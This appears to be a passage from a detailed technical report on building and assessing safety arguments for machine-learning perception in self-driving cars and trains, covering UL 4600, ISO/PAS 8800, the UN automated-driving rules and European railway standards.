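In each case, the developer has to consider the topic but does not have to build a vehicle that copes perfectly with it. Teams dismiss hazards too easily, and a prompt makes it harder to leave the analysis out without anyone noticing. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists mistakes to avoid in safety arguments, including calling a lightning strike on a moving vehicle "unrealistic" despite data showing that such strikes happen.

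### From a perception clause to its evidence

The standard treats learned components in the same way. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes clause 8.4.1 of the draft that the panel voted on in December 2019. According to UL (2019), that draft is nearly identical to the first edition. The clause requires a claim that the vehicle's perception of its surroundings performs acceptably. The supporting evidence must include the false negative rate (how often the system misses real objects) and the false positive rate (how often it reports objects that aren't there). The developer may add other relevant metrics.

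Suppose a robotaxi has a camera and a lidar, and tests show that each misses 1% of pedestrians at 30 metres. The clause does not specify whether 1% is good enough, so the developer has to argue that it is. The developer could argue that each sensor will usually detect the pedestrians the other misses. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 times. But if half of the camera's misses happen when the lidar also misses, perhaps because of heavy rain, both will miss once in 200 times, or fifty times as often. Koopman, Kane and Black include assumed independence between sensors in their list of mistakes. To support the claim, the developer would need to measure how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian, including in rain if rain is part of the operational design domain.

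A model with good error rates may also have learned the wrong thing. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine a model that, because of a coincidence in its training data, uses the colour of people's shirts to predict whether they will step into the road. The test designers might vary the weather, the pedestrian's size and the clutter in the scene without ever thinking to vary shirt colour. UL 4600 covers the effects of biased training data, so the safety case should address this sort of problem, but the standard provides no technique that is sure to find it. ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification for AI in road vehicles, deals with the learned component in more detail.

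### Safety performance indicators

In a 2020 article, Koopman and Wagner admitted that no one had found a way to prove that a system built on machine learning is safe. They thought a developer can know at launch only that a car appears safe. UL 4600 therefore has a chapter on measurements that help a developer discover after launch if the safety case was wrong.

The standard calls these measurements safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measured quantity with a threshold that bears on a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer must find the flaw in the argument. The robotaxi camera's 1% miss rate becomes an indicator only when the developer sets a limit for it and links that limit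 to a claim. Cornering smoothness is usually not an indicator, because it tends to affect comfort more than safety.

Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Others can give earlier warning, for example by counting the pedestrians that one sensor misses but another detects.

For rare events, the developer has to look at the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. If the fleet has driven 50 million km and the true rate equals that limit, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, so one incident is only weak evidence against the claim. The chance of three or more is about 1.4%, so three would be strong evidence against it. In slides for Edge Case Research, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) describe how the developer then traces the cause, which may lie in the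 training data, the testing or the operating procedures, and revises the vehicle, the safety case and the estimate of risk.

However, developers set indicators only for claims they have thought to make. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco recorded at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. Many such incidents involve no crash. A car that cannot interpret its surroundings may stop to avoid hitting anything and block a fire engine. If a company's safety case covered only collisions, its indicators would not detect these blockages. Koopman and Widen conclude that the industry needs a broader definition of safety.

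### Who judges the safety case

The first edition required both a self-audit by the developer and an independent assessment. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the development team made the technical judgement, while the independent assessor mainly checked that the safety case was complete and traceable. In the second edition, the assessor examines the technical substance as well as the form, according to Koopman's *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2* (2022).

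The independent assessor may work for the developer, as long as they are at arm's length from the development team. Koopman has encouraged companies to use outside firms, but the standard does not require it. The standard also does not require a developer to publish any of the safety case, and the assessment report states how far the developer has conformed without revealing what the safety case contains. UL does not issue a certificate, and Koopman told Mobility Engineering that only the people in the room know about the assessor's sign-off.

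A company that uses UL 4600 voluntarily doesn't have to show its safety argument to anyone outside the company, and the public may not even know that the argument exists. This secrecy is the weakest part of the scheme. Under SW01, by contrast, a regulator reviewed the provider's argument.

### Whether the list helps

Koopman argues that prompts preserve what engineers have learned without dictating a design. Prompts record problems, which tend to go out of date more slowly than the solutions that prescriptive rules usually record. For example, a carmaker has to consider black tyre marks on a black road whether it uses lidar or only cameras, but a rule about how to mount a lidar would be useless to a carmaker that uses only cameras. Prompts therefore avoid much of what the Robens committee disliked about prescription.

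They still need updating as vehicles meet new problems. In 2021, Koopman expected a new edition every year or two, but the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest in June 2026.

A more serious worry is that developers will treat the list as a form to fill in. A team could write a plausible paragraph under each prompt without learning anything about its vehicle. Koopman answers complaints about the standard's length by saying that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". This is reasonable, but it relies on the developer's judgement about what matters, and the list exists because that judgement can fail. The first edition also had the assessor concentrate on completeness, which a team can easily achieve by responding to every prompt. The second edition's change should help if the assessor has the time and skill to challenge the answers. Most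 safety cases are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

Developers also had few examples to learn from. In 2021, Koopman described creating example safety cases as "an ongoing project". Uber's self-driving unit had published a *Safety Case Framework* in July 2019, before UL 4600 came out, and allowed anyone to use it. Beuse saw the two as complementary, but warned that "anybody who picks up UL 4600 has work to do" and that nobody could design a vehicle from the standard alone. Gatik, which runs driverless delivery trucks, bases its safety case framework on UL 4600, according to the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement.

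UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and expects developers to add topics. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a long articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. Someone writing a general checklist might well include articulated buses but would be unlikely to predict this error. The standard's prompts make it more likely that someone has considered known kinds of problems, but the developer still has to find new ones.

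### Which regulators require a safety case

The largest step towards making safety cases compulsory came on 24 June 2026, when the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted global rules for automated driving systems (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws.

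Under the proposed technical regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the two drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

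The UN rules take an approach close to that of UL 4600, but they set a minimum level of safety. Manufacturers must provide evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and UN News (2026) reports that it must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This requirement is still a goal, and manufacturers and authorities will have to decide which human drivers to compare the system with, and on which roads.

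The secretary of the UN working party told the news agency AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News gave an earlier date, about a month after the vote, possibly because the two instruments follow different procedures. The FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

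Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar goal. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

China helped lead the work on the UN technical regulation, but its own draft standard is more prescriptive. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that officials had finished drafting the mandatory national standard and were seeking approval for it. The draft covers the core technical content of the UN text and adds more detailed technical requirements and a uniform set of test scenarios. Uniform scenarios make vehicles easier to compare, but they also give manufacturers a fixed test to design for. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that an automated system can "over-fit" to such a test, as a student might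 memorise the answers, and suggest randomly varying the test conditions.

According to Koopman and Widen, the US federal road safety regulator has mostly relied on specific tests for conventional vehicle features, and on recalls once a pattern of harm appears. A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would go further for driverless trucks that cross state lines. UL Standards & Engagement, which stands to gain if more companies adopt UL 4600, says manufacturers would have to make a safety case showing that a truck with an automated driving system is at least as safe as one without it.

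## How does ISO/PAS 8800 build the argument for a learned component?

Unlike UL 4600, whose safety case covers a whole vehicle, ISO/PAS 8800 covers only the parts that use AI, such as a network that finds road signs in camera images. The developer has to produce a safety argument, which the specification calls an "assurance argument", that those parts do not create unreasonable risk.

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives the committee's reasons for this approach. Uses of AI vary so widely, and the technology changes so fast, that the committee found it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce residual risk to an acceptable level. The techniques were too immature to prescribe, so the committee concentrated on principles for building an argument for each project.

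The specification applies to mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It deals mainly with machine learning but, according to ISO, does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Most camera systems use deep networks, so their developers have to work out much of that detail themselves.

### Faults, and shortfalls without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake. But a car can also be dangerous when every part works as its designers intended. For example, when the sun is low behind a stop sign, the car's neural network may not recognise the sign even though the lens, chip and code all work correctly.

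ISO 21448 covers hazards of this second type, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It calls the weakness in the network a functional insufficiency, and the low sun that exposes it a triggering condition. It also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer reduces the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. The developer must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that few remain.

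ISO/PAS 8800 extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For faults, it adapts ISO 26262 to AI, and an annex covers the gaps in that standard when it is applied to machine learning. For insufficiencies, it adds a causal model that runs from a root cause, such as too few foggy images in the training data, through the model's errors to the harm they could cause. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance and does not need to perceive its surroundings.

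### A provisional document

PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO issues quickly to meet an urgent need. According to ISO, a PAS can last at most six years, after which ISO must turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 reaches that limit in December 2030.

ISO has already begun to replace ISO/PAS 8800. In October 2026 it registered two parts of a planned International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are meant to add more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, so the series may become more prescriptive as techniques mature. The same working group started two technical reports in June 2026, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*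 and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could help with some of the gaps described below.

### From a missed stop sign to a requirement

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, takes an example sign detector through most of the specification's life cycle. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction without slowing down. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of such vehicle-level hazards to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and starts once that analysis has produced requirements for the learned component.

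In the example, engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Hawkins does not give the number, but suppose it is one, and the car meets 500 stop signs in that distance. The chance of missing any one sign must then be no more than 1 in 500. The detector sees each sign in many successive frames of video, so the engineers have to convert a limit on missed signs into a limit on missed frames. They arrive at three safety requirements:

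- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must rarely report a stop sign that isn't there. The wording is ambiguous, but the limit appears to be 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car takes about 170 frames to cover 80 metres, so the first requirement lets the detector miss about eight of them. Scattered misses are harmless, but the network may miss a sign behind a branch in every frame. If all the misses fell on the same signs, a detector could meet the 95% average while missing 25 of the 500 signs completely. An assessor would therefore want to know whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all frames together.

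The next step turns these into requirements that a machine learning team can test. Hawkins uses a single measure, mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. The model must score at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the model meets the first safety requirement. Average precision is the area under a curve of precision against recall, the share of real signs that the model finds. Precision cannot exceed 1, so an area of 0.90 shows only that recall can reach at least 0.90. A model that never finds more than 92% of signs could pass the test and still miss the required 95%. Hawkins says the developer must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, but the example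 does not include that justification. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe more generally that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements, or how to choose target values for them.

### Data and design

Hawkins sets data requirements under four headings. Relevance means the images resemble what the car's camera will see on British roads. Accuracy means people have drawn the boxes round the signs correctly. Balance concerns the number of images of each type of sign, and completeness means the images cover each workable combination of weather, light, obscuration and damage.

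The team in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, taken in Germany with a different camera. It argues that the cameras perform comparably and removes signs that Britain does not use. It also merges several rare wildlife warnings into one type, because it has too few images of each. The requirement called for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, so to justify merging them the team must explain why a driverless car can treat a deer warning like any other animal warning.

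Completeness is harder to achieve. The six features have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there are 74,304 combinations, more than the number of images. Some will not occur in practice, but the team still lacks images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. It uses generative AI for rain and glare and checks a random sample of the results. If the synthetic rain differs from real rain in a way people cannot see, the trained model could work well only on the synthetic kind.

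The team starts with a network previously used in an autonomous truck and retrains it on the new images. It trains many candidates, keeps those that meet the requirements on internal test data, and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. The team logs the reason for each choice. The car also has safeguards outside the model. An earlier processing step can reject an image that is too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state, and the car combines the detector's output with other sources of information.

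### Testing and the analysis of errors

People who did not develop the model create the verification data. They add images at the extremes of each range and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Fog is the team's biggest concern, and part of the team's task is to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver.

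The test result is a graph of the model's score against the amount of haze software added to the images. The chosen model's score stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is useful evidence about where performance starts to fail, but it doesn't show how far a person could see at that level or how many signs a person would miss. The developer would need both figures to support the comparison with human drivers.

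ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause on safety analysis, in which the developer works out the causes and possible consequences of an error. An annex illustrates one technique, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, draws the system as a set of controllers and the things they control, lists unsafe control actions and looks for possible causes of each one. For the stop-sign detector, an unsafe control action would be the car failing to brake as it approaches a junction. The cause might be fog, or it might be that the object database was full and discarded the sign, a fault that would never appear in a test of the detector alone.

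If the component meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the developer must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. The specification therefore allows a flawed detector if the rest of the car can make up for the flaw. Hawkins suggests that the engineers might restrict the car to driving in fog up to a certain level.

### Which clauses fix a process

The mandatory clauses that Hawkins lists combine duties that an inspector can check by reading records with duties that the inspector must use judgement to check.

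| Clause | What the developer must do | What the developer must show by argument |
|---|---|---|
| 9, safety requirements | Trace each requirement to its source and report any shortfall | The requirements are reasonable for preventing or limiting dangerous errors |
| 10, design | Assign requirements to components and compare the development computer with the one in the vehicle | The technology is capable of meeting the requirements, and the safety measures are sufficient |
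| 11, data | Define a life cycle for the data sets, analyse their weaknesses and link data requirements to safety requirements | The countermeasures deal with weaknesses that could violate a safety requirement |
| 12, testing | Test the components and the integrated AI system, with pass/fail criteria for each component test | The component tests verify the requirements adequately |

Words such as "sufficient", "reasonable" and "adequately" carry most of the weight in the last column.

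Clause 14 covers the period after launch, which Hawkins's example does not. The developer must plan how to collect data from the field, evaluate the risk they reveal and periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument. For the stop-sign detector, the company might compare detections with a map of known signs. If a city installed signs with a new reflective coating and the detector missed more signs there, the company would have to check whether its claim that its data were representative still held. It might then retrain the model, which it would have to validate and approve again before sending it to the cars.

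### Assembling the argument with AMLAS

An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 gives an example structure for the argument, but developers also need a way to assemble the argument. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York had earlier developed a method for this, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the BSI example follows closely. Each of the six stages in AMLAS produces a fragment of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation and documents that serve as evidence.

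The first stage, scoping, supplies the top goal and its context. Here the goal would be that the detector meets its three safety requirements, and the context would be the roads and weather in which the car will drive. The second stage, requirements, divides this goal into two subgoals. The developer has to show that a mean average precision of 0.90 over the stated conditions is a valid translation of the safety requirements, and that the model achieves that precision.

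The next three stages support the claim that the model achieves it. Data management adds a claim that the images are good enough, with the data requirements and the checks on labels as evidence. Model learning adds a claim that the team chose and trained the model sensibly, with the development log and internal tests as evidence. Model verification adds a claim that the model meets its requirements on data its developers have not used, and the haze graph is part of the evidence.

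In the last stage, deployment, the developer puts the model into the vehicle's systems and argues that the safety requirements still hold with the real camera, the real computer and the delays between them. Hawkins's argument has five fragments and stops at verification, so it would leave this claim unsupported.

A reader can follow the finished argument from the top goal down to a particular test report, and can question each link along the way. The ISO draft of August 2024 addressed this with "assurance claim points", which mark an assumption, a step of reasoning or an item of evidence and attach a further argument for trusting it. For example, the developer would have to argue at the box for the haze graph that haze added by software is a fair substitute for fog.

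### What a 99.5% pass rate is worth

Such doubts lead to assurance uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose a way to quantify it. They begin with the premise that a test result depends on the quality of the test data, which in turn depends on how well the developer has understood the driving conditions. This partly answers the criticism of AMLAS described earlier, that an assessor cannot judge the data and the model separately.

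Suppose, for example, that a model must achieve a recall of at least 98%, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. But 3 of 1,000 checked labels are wrong, and the developer claims without support that the test data represent real driving. It is then unclear how much of the 1.5-point margin remains.

Herd and Burton use subjective logic, a form of reasoning in which an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, disbelief is the weight against it, and uncertainty is the weight that the evidence has not yet committed to either side. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the parts are:

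belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

For 8 successes in 10 tests, belief is 0.67, disbelief 0.17 and uncertainty 0.17. For 800 in 1,000, the success rate is the same but uncertainty falls to 0.002. The method gets a single estimate of the success rate by adding half the uncertainty to the belief, which treats an unknown case as equally likely to succeed or fail.

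The 40,000 tests give a belief of 0.9950 and almost no uncertainty. The label check gives an opinion about whether to trust those tests, with a belief of 997/1,002, or 0.9950. The method then "discounts" the test result by multiplying its belief and disbelief by 0.9950, the belief in the labels, and assigning the remainder to uncertainty. The remainder counts as uncertainty because wrong labels make some of the test results uninformative, without showing that the model failed more often.

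No count supports the claim that the data are representative, so someone has to choose how strongly to believe it. Suppose the assessor chooses 0.99. The last column below gives the lower bound on recall at 95% confidence, so by this calculation there is a 5% chance that the true recall is lower.

| Evidence taken into account | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated recall | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
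| Tests only | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Tests and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.4% |
| Tests, label check and claim of representative data | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.9% |

The final estimate of 98.76% is still above the 98% target, but the lower bound is more than a point below it. The chance that the true recall misses the target is about 18%. The bound falls so far because the estimate is now only as certain as one from about 131 tests. Running another 40,000 tests on the same data would hardly reduce that uncertainty, since nearly all of it comes from the data.

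Fraunhofer IKS, the German research institute where Herd and Burton worked, describes a similar reduction for a model with a measured recall of 98%. A cautious estimate was 96%, which fell to about 95% after the researchers accounted for how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) calculates an uncertainty of 0.0008 from the results of a model that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, then adds more by judgement because the quality of the data set was unknown.

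### What the assessor still has to judge

In the 99.5% example, the outcome depends on the assessor's belief that the data are representative, the one number that nobody measured. If the assessor set this belief at 0.97 instead of 0.99, the estimate itself would drop to 97.8% and miss the target. To keep the lower bound above 98%, the belief would have to exceed about 0.997. I doubt any assessor can tell by judgement whether a data set deserves 0.99 or 0.997.

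 The calculation makes this dependence visible, which a bare figure of 99.5% would not, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

The assessor also has to accept several choices within the method. Counting half of the uncertainty as success is a convention. Counting none of it would give an estimate of 98.01%, barely above the target. Herd and Burton also chose one discounting rule from several, and another could give a different answer. Someone must decide in advance whether the estimate or the lower bound has to meet the target, since here one does and the other doesn't.

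The method also covers only doubts that someone has entered. If the developer never considered signs with a new reflective coating, the calculation leaves them out, and the lower bound will look better than it should.

A developer can replace some of the judgement with evidence. Suppose the company picks 1,000 scenes at random from the roads where the car will drive and finds a match for each in its test data. The belief in representativeness rises to 1,000/1,002, or 0.998, which raises the lower bound to about 98.1%, just enough to pass. The company would still have to define a match, and the network may respond quite differently to two foggy junctions that look alike to the person comparing them.

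## How do railways approve a technology that has no accepted techniques?

A European railway needs an authority's permission before it puts a new type of train or signalling installation into service, whereas a carmaker can choose whether to follow ISO/PAS 8800. For any significant change, EU law also requires a risk assessment and an independent review of it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* gives applicants three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. One resembles a prescriptive standard, and another requires the applicant to argue from its own estimate of the risk. EN 50716, a prescriptive standard for railway software, recommends against machine learning in any function with a safety integrity level (SIL).

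### Three ways to accept a risk

The applicant (the "proposer" in the regulation) first judges whether a change that affects safety is significant. It considers the worst credible result of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, how easily it can monitor and reverse the change, and whether recent smaller changes add up to a significant one. Novelty, which SW01's evidence levels do not consider, helps decide whether the full process applies, but it does not determine how much evidence is enough.

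For a significant change, the applicant lists the foreseeable hazards and deals with each under at least one of three principles. The simplest is to follow a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard if the applicant applies it correctly. If the code is not widely recognised in the railway industry, the applicant must justify it to the independent assessment body. Once a suitable code covers the hazard, the applicant need not analyse the risk further. An applicant that departs from the code must show that its alternative is at least as safe.

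Another option is to compare the new system with a reference system that has already proved acceptably safe in use. The reference system must still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions.

If neither principle covers a hazard, the applicant must estimate the risk explicitly by working out how often the hazard could cause an accident and how bad the accident would be, then comparing the result with criteria from EU or national rules. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note from the French rail safety authority, describes this principle as especially useful for disruptive innovations, which have no established good practice and no similar system to compare with. Most learned components need explicit estimation because the other two principles don't cover them. The assessment body is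 not allowed to impose a principle, so an applicant can still try one of the other two, as a German project described below did.

### One failure in a billion hours

For explicit estimates, the regulation sets design targets for electronic functions whose failure could lead directly to an accident.

| Accident | Typical result | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many people affected and several deaths | One per billion operating hours |
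| Critical | Very few people affected and at least one death | One per ten million operating hours |

An applicant that demonstrates the relevant failure rate does not have to reduce it further. The applicant may use a less demanding target if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. A country can also set a stricter target through a national rule if it needs one to keep its railways as safe as they are. EPSF calls this principle of non-regression, known in French as *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"), fundamental to railway safety.

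As the earlier calculation showed, no developer can show by testing alone that a system meets the billion-hour target. The regulation therefore also requires the applicant to control systematic faults with safety and quality processes that match the target and come from "commonly acknowledged relevant standards". An applicant who chose explicit estimation because no code of practice existed still needs standards for these processes.

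Railways have three main standards, which Henon (2025) summarises in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a talk for the International Union of Railways. EN 50126 covers the process of designing a system. EN 50129 covers the safety case, which must show that the developer has dealt with every systematic and random error in its log. The log should be as exhaustive as possible. EN 50716 requires each piece of software to match its detailed specification. A safety case under EN 50129 therefore normally relies on software that satisfies a more prescriptive standard.

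The assessment body then reports on the applicant's process and its results. The body may be part of the applicant's own organisation if it is independent and competent. The applicant decides what to do about the report but must justify any disagreement in writing. When a significant change needs authorisation, the national safety authority may ask for more checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Approval therefore depends heavily on the assessment body's judgement, and the body has few accepted techniques for assessing a learned component.

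### "Not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards

In 2023, CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, published EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*), which replaced two older railway software standards. It has five integrity levels, from Basic Integrity to SIL 4, and grades techniques in tables much like those of IEC 61508. Table A.3, on software architecture, has an entry for artificial intelligence and machine learning, shown here with three neighbouring entries.

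| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive programming, in which software checks its own data for anomalies | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety bag, an independent monitor | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
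| Fully defined interfaces | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A developer may still use the technique if it records its reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a related document. The table also lists approved combinations of techniques. If a developer uses one of these, the assessor must accept the choice and check only whether the developer applied the techniques correctly. If the developer uses a different set and can justify it, the assessor "may find this acceptable". A developer who chooses machine learning therefore has to justify that choice to the assessor, which users of the approved combinations don't have to do, and the assessor could reject it late in an expensive project.

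Deleting the entry for machine learning would leave much of the difficulty in place, because other tables also contain requirements that are hard for machine learning to meet. One is traceability, which is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. The standard lets developers record reasons for omitting a highly recommended technique or using one it does not recommend, but it has no such provision for omitting a mandatory one. According to the standard's own annex on machine learning, developers cannot break system requirements down into parts that they can trace into a trained model.

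The annex lists four challenges, which largely match the gaps under the "4+1" principles described earlier. CENELEC is not confident that existing techniques or those under development can solve these problems. It adds that no generally recognised good practice has yet emerged. Regulation 402/2013 requires similar recognition for a code of practice.

In April 2026, CENELEC asked its members to comment by 26 June on a draft amendment to its *Railway Applications*. The draft keeps the ratings and the four challenges, and adds no technical requirements. The stated reason is that the industry lacks "mature and widely accepted standards" for verifying and validating such systems, which makes it hard to adopt less restrictive provisions.

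The draft clarifies that Table A.3 covers the architecture of software that runs in service, and does not apply directly to support tools or the production of source code. The entry therefore does not prevent an engineer from using a language model to draft test cases for a SIL 4 interlocking, the system that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. Other rules still apply to the tool. For example, if it depends on a model that its vendor keeps changing, the engineer should record the version so that somebody can reproduce the work.

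The restriction matches industry practice. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, most of them engineers at the train maker Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that railways currently use AI only where it is not critical to safety, such as in maintenance analysis.

### What the French authority would ask for

EPSF's note was written by an internal group that says it has no expertise in machine learning and wants to start a discussion. The note is still useful because EPSF is an authority that would have to make the decision. EPSF authorises a whole vehicle or fixed installation and would never approve a learned component by itself, so the applicant must include the component in the safety demonstration for the whole.

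The note illustrates this with a camera system that looks for obstacles ahead of a driverless train. If it reports a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, the train brakes hard. If it reports smoke, the train speeds up to the permitted limit, because stopping beside a trackside fire could let the fire spread to the train. Confusing a tree with a rock does no harm. Safety depends on how reliably the system recognises a clear track and how reliably it recognises smoke, and an overall accuracy score would not show either figure.

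EPSF wants the part of the system that contains the model to meet three conditions:

- **Certifiable.** The applicant must demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a stated scope of use, and monitor whether it holds over time. Accuracy includes giving the answer soon enough to be useful. A new type of signal gantry or a tinted windscreen in front of the camera could reduce it.
- **Reproducible.** After an accident, investigators must be able to replay what the model did. For now, EPSF takes this to mean that the model stops learning once it enters service and that a robust recorder stores its inputs.
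- **Auditable.** Outsiders must be able to examine it. The applicant should describe the model's architecture, training, validation and hardware, with reasons for the main choices.

The demand for replay comes from how railways learn from experience. French operators report more than 20,000 safety events to EPSF each year, and investigators look for the root causes of those they could learn from. They would also need to understand why a model gave a particular answer, which may require special tools.

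EPSF thinks developers can already meet some of its requirements but will probably need more research to meet others. It asks how an applicant could show that training data represent the real railway, how many tests would be enough, and whether certificates need periodic review. An applicant cannot avoid these technical questions by writing a better safety argument.

### As good as a driver

Driverless metros already run in several cities, mostly on closed tracks, but regional trains run through open country, where people, cars and fallen trees can get in their way. The government-funded German project safe.trAIn worked on a perception system to detect these obstacles. Zeller (2025) presented the results for the engineering company Siemens in *safe.trAIn*.

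The project set its target by comparison with a reference system, the human driver, rather than by explicit estimation. The perception system had to be "overall as good as driver". The project took this to mean missing about 1% of obstacles, based on an earlier German study and the project's own further analysis.

This target is far easier to test than a rate per hour. By the formula used earlier, 300 independent encounters without a miss would support it at 95% confidence. It may also be much less strict. If a train meets somebody on the track once every 10,000 operating hours, a detector that misses 1% of people would fail dangerously once every million hours, ten times as often as the design target for critical accidents allows. Comparing the detector with a driver avoids the design target, because an applicant does not have to estimate a risk that a reference system already covers.

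It is harder to decide whether a driver is a suitable reference, because the camera and the driver do the same job but fail in different ways. A tired driver might miss a person, while a network might miss everyone who is crouching. Where a new system deviates from its reference, the regulation requires the applicant to show that it is at least as safe. Matching the driver's average over a set of test scenarios would be only part of showing this.

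The project's safety case strategy has five "pillars", which are meant to make up for one another's weaknesses:

1. A development process addresses a list of more than 20 known concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels and data drift. For each concern, the team writes requirements it can verify and collects evidence that they are met.
2. The architecture combines cameras with lidar, and learned detectors with conventional ones, so that one can catch what another misses.
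3. Experts examine whether the system gives the right answers for the right reasons.
4. The team tests with real and simulated data.
5. Monitors watch for unfamiliar inputs during operation. In one example, a monitor correctly picked out a shopping cart that was not among the objects the system was designed for.

The third pillar shows how immature some of this evidence is. The researchers tested whether a network had learned the concepts of a vehicle and a human on the rails. Both concepts had identical scores, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the network was relying on their shared context. That could be reassuring, or it could mean that the network responded more to the surroundings than to the person. Zeller acknowledges that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting such scores or setting thresholds.

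safe.trAIn produced a target, a structure for the safety case and a virtual test field in which to collect evidence. Zeller does not report a measured failure rate for the complete perception system, and no authority has approved it for service. He notes that the rail industry still has no safety standard for perception with AI.

### A simple checker for each output

The other approach is to build the system so that its safety does not depend on the learned component. A network outputs an answer in a form that is easy to verify, and a conventional program checks the answer before the train uses it. Henon describes a proof of concept that determines how far ahead the track is clear.

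A neural network marks the path of the track in an image from one camera. The checker, which uses no machine learning, searches for rails along that path in an image from a second camera. It then tests whether they could be two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart, the standard gauge, with plausible curves and slopes. If so, it calculates the distance to the end of the visible track; otherwise, it reports a clear distance of zero.

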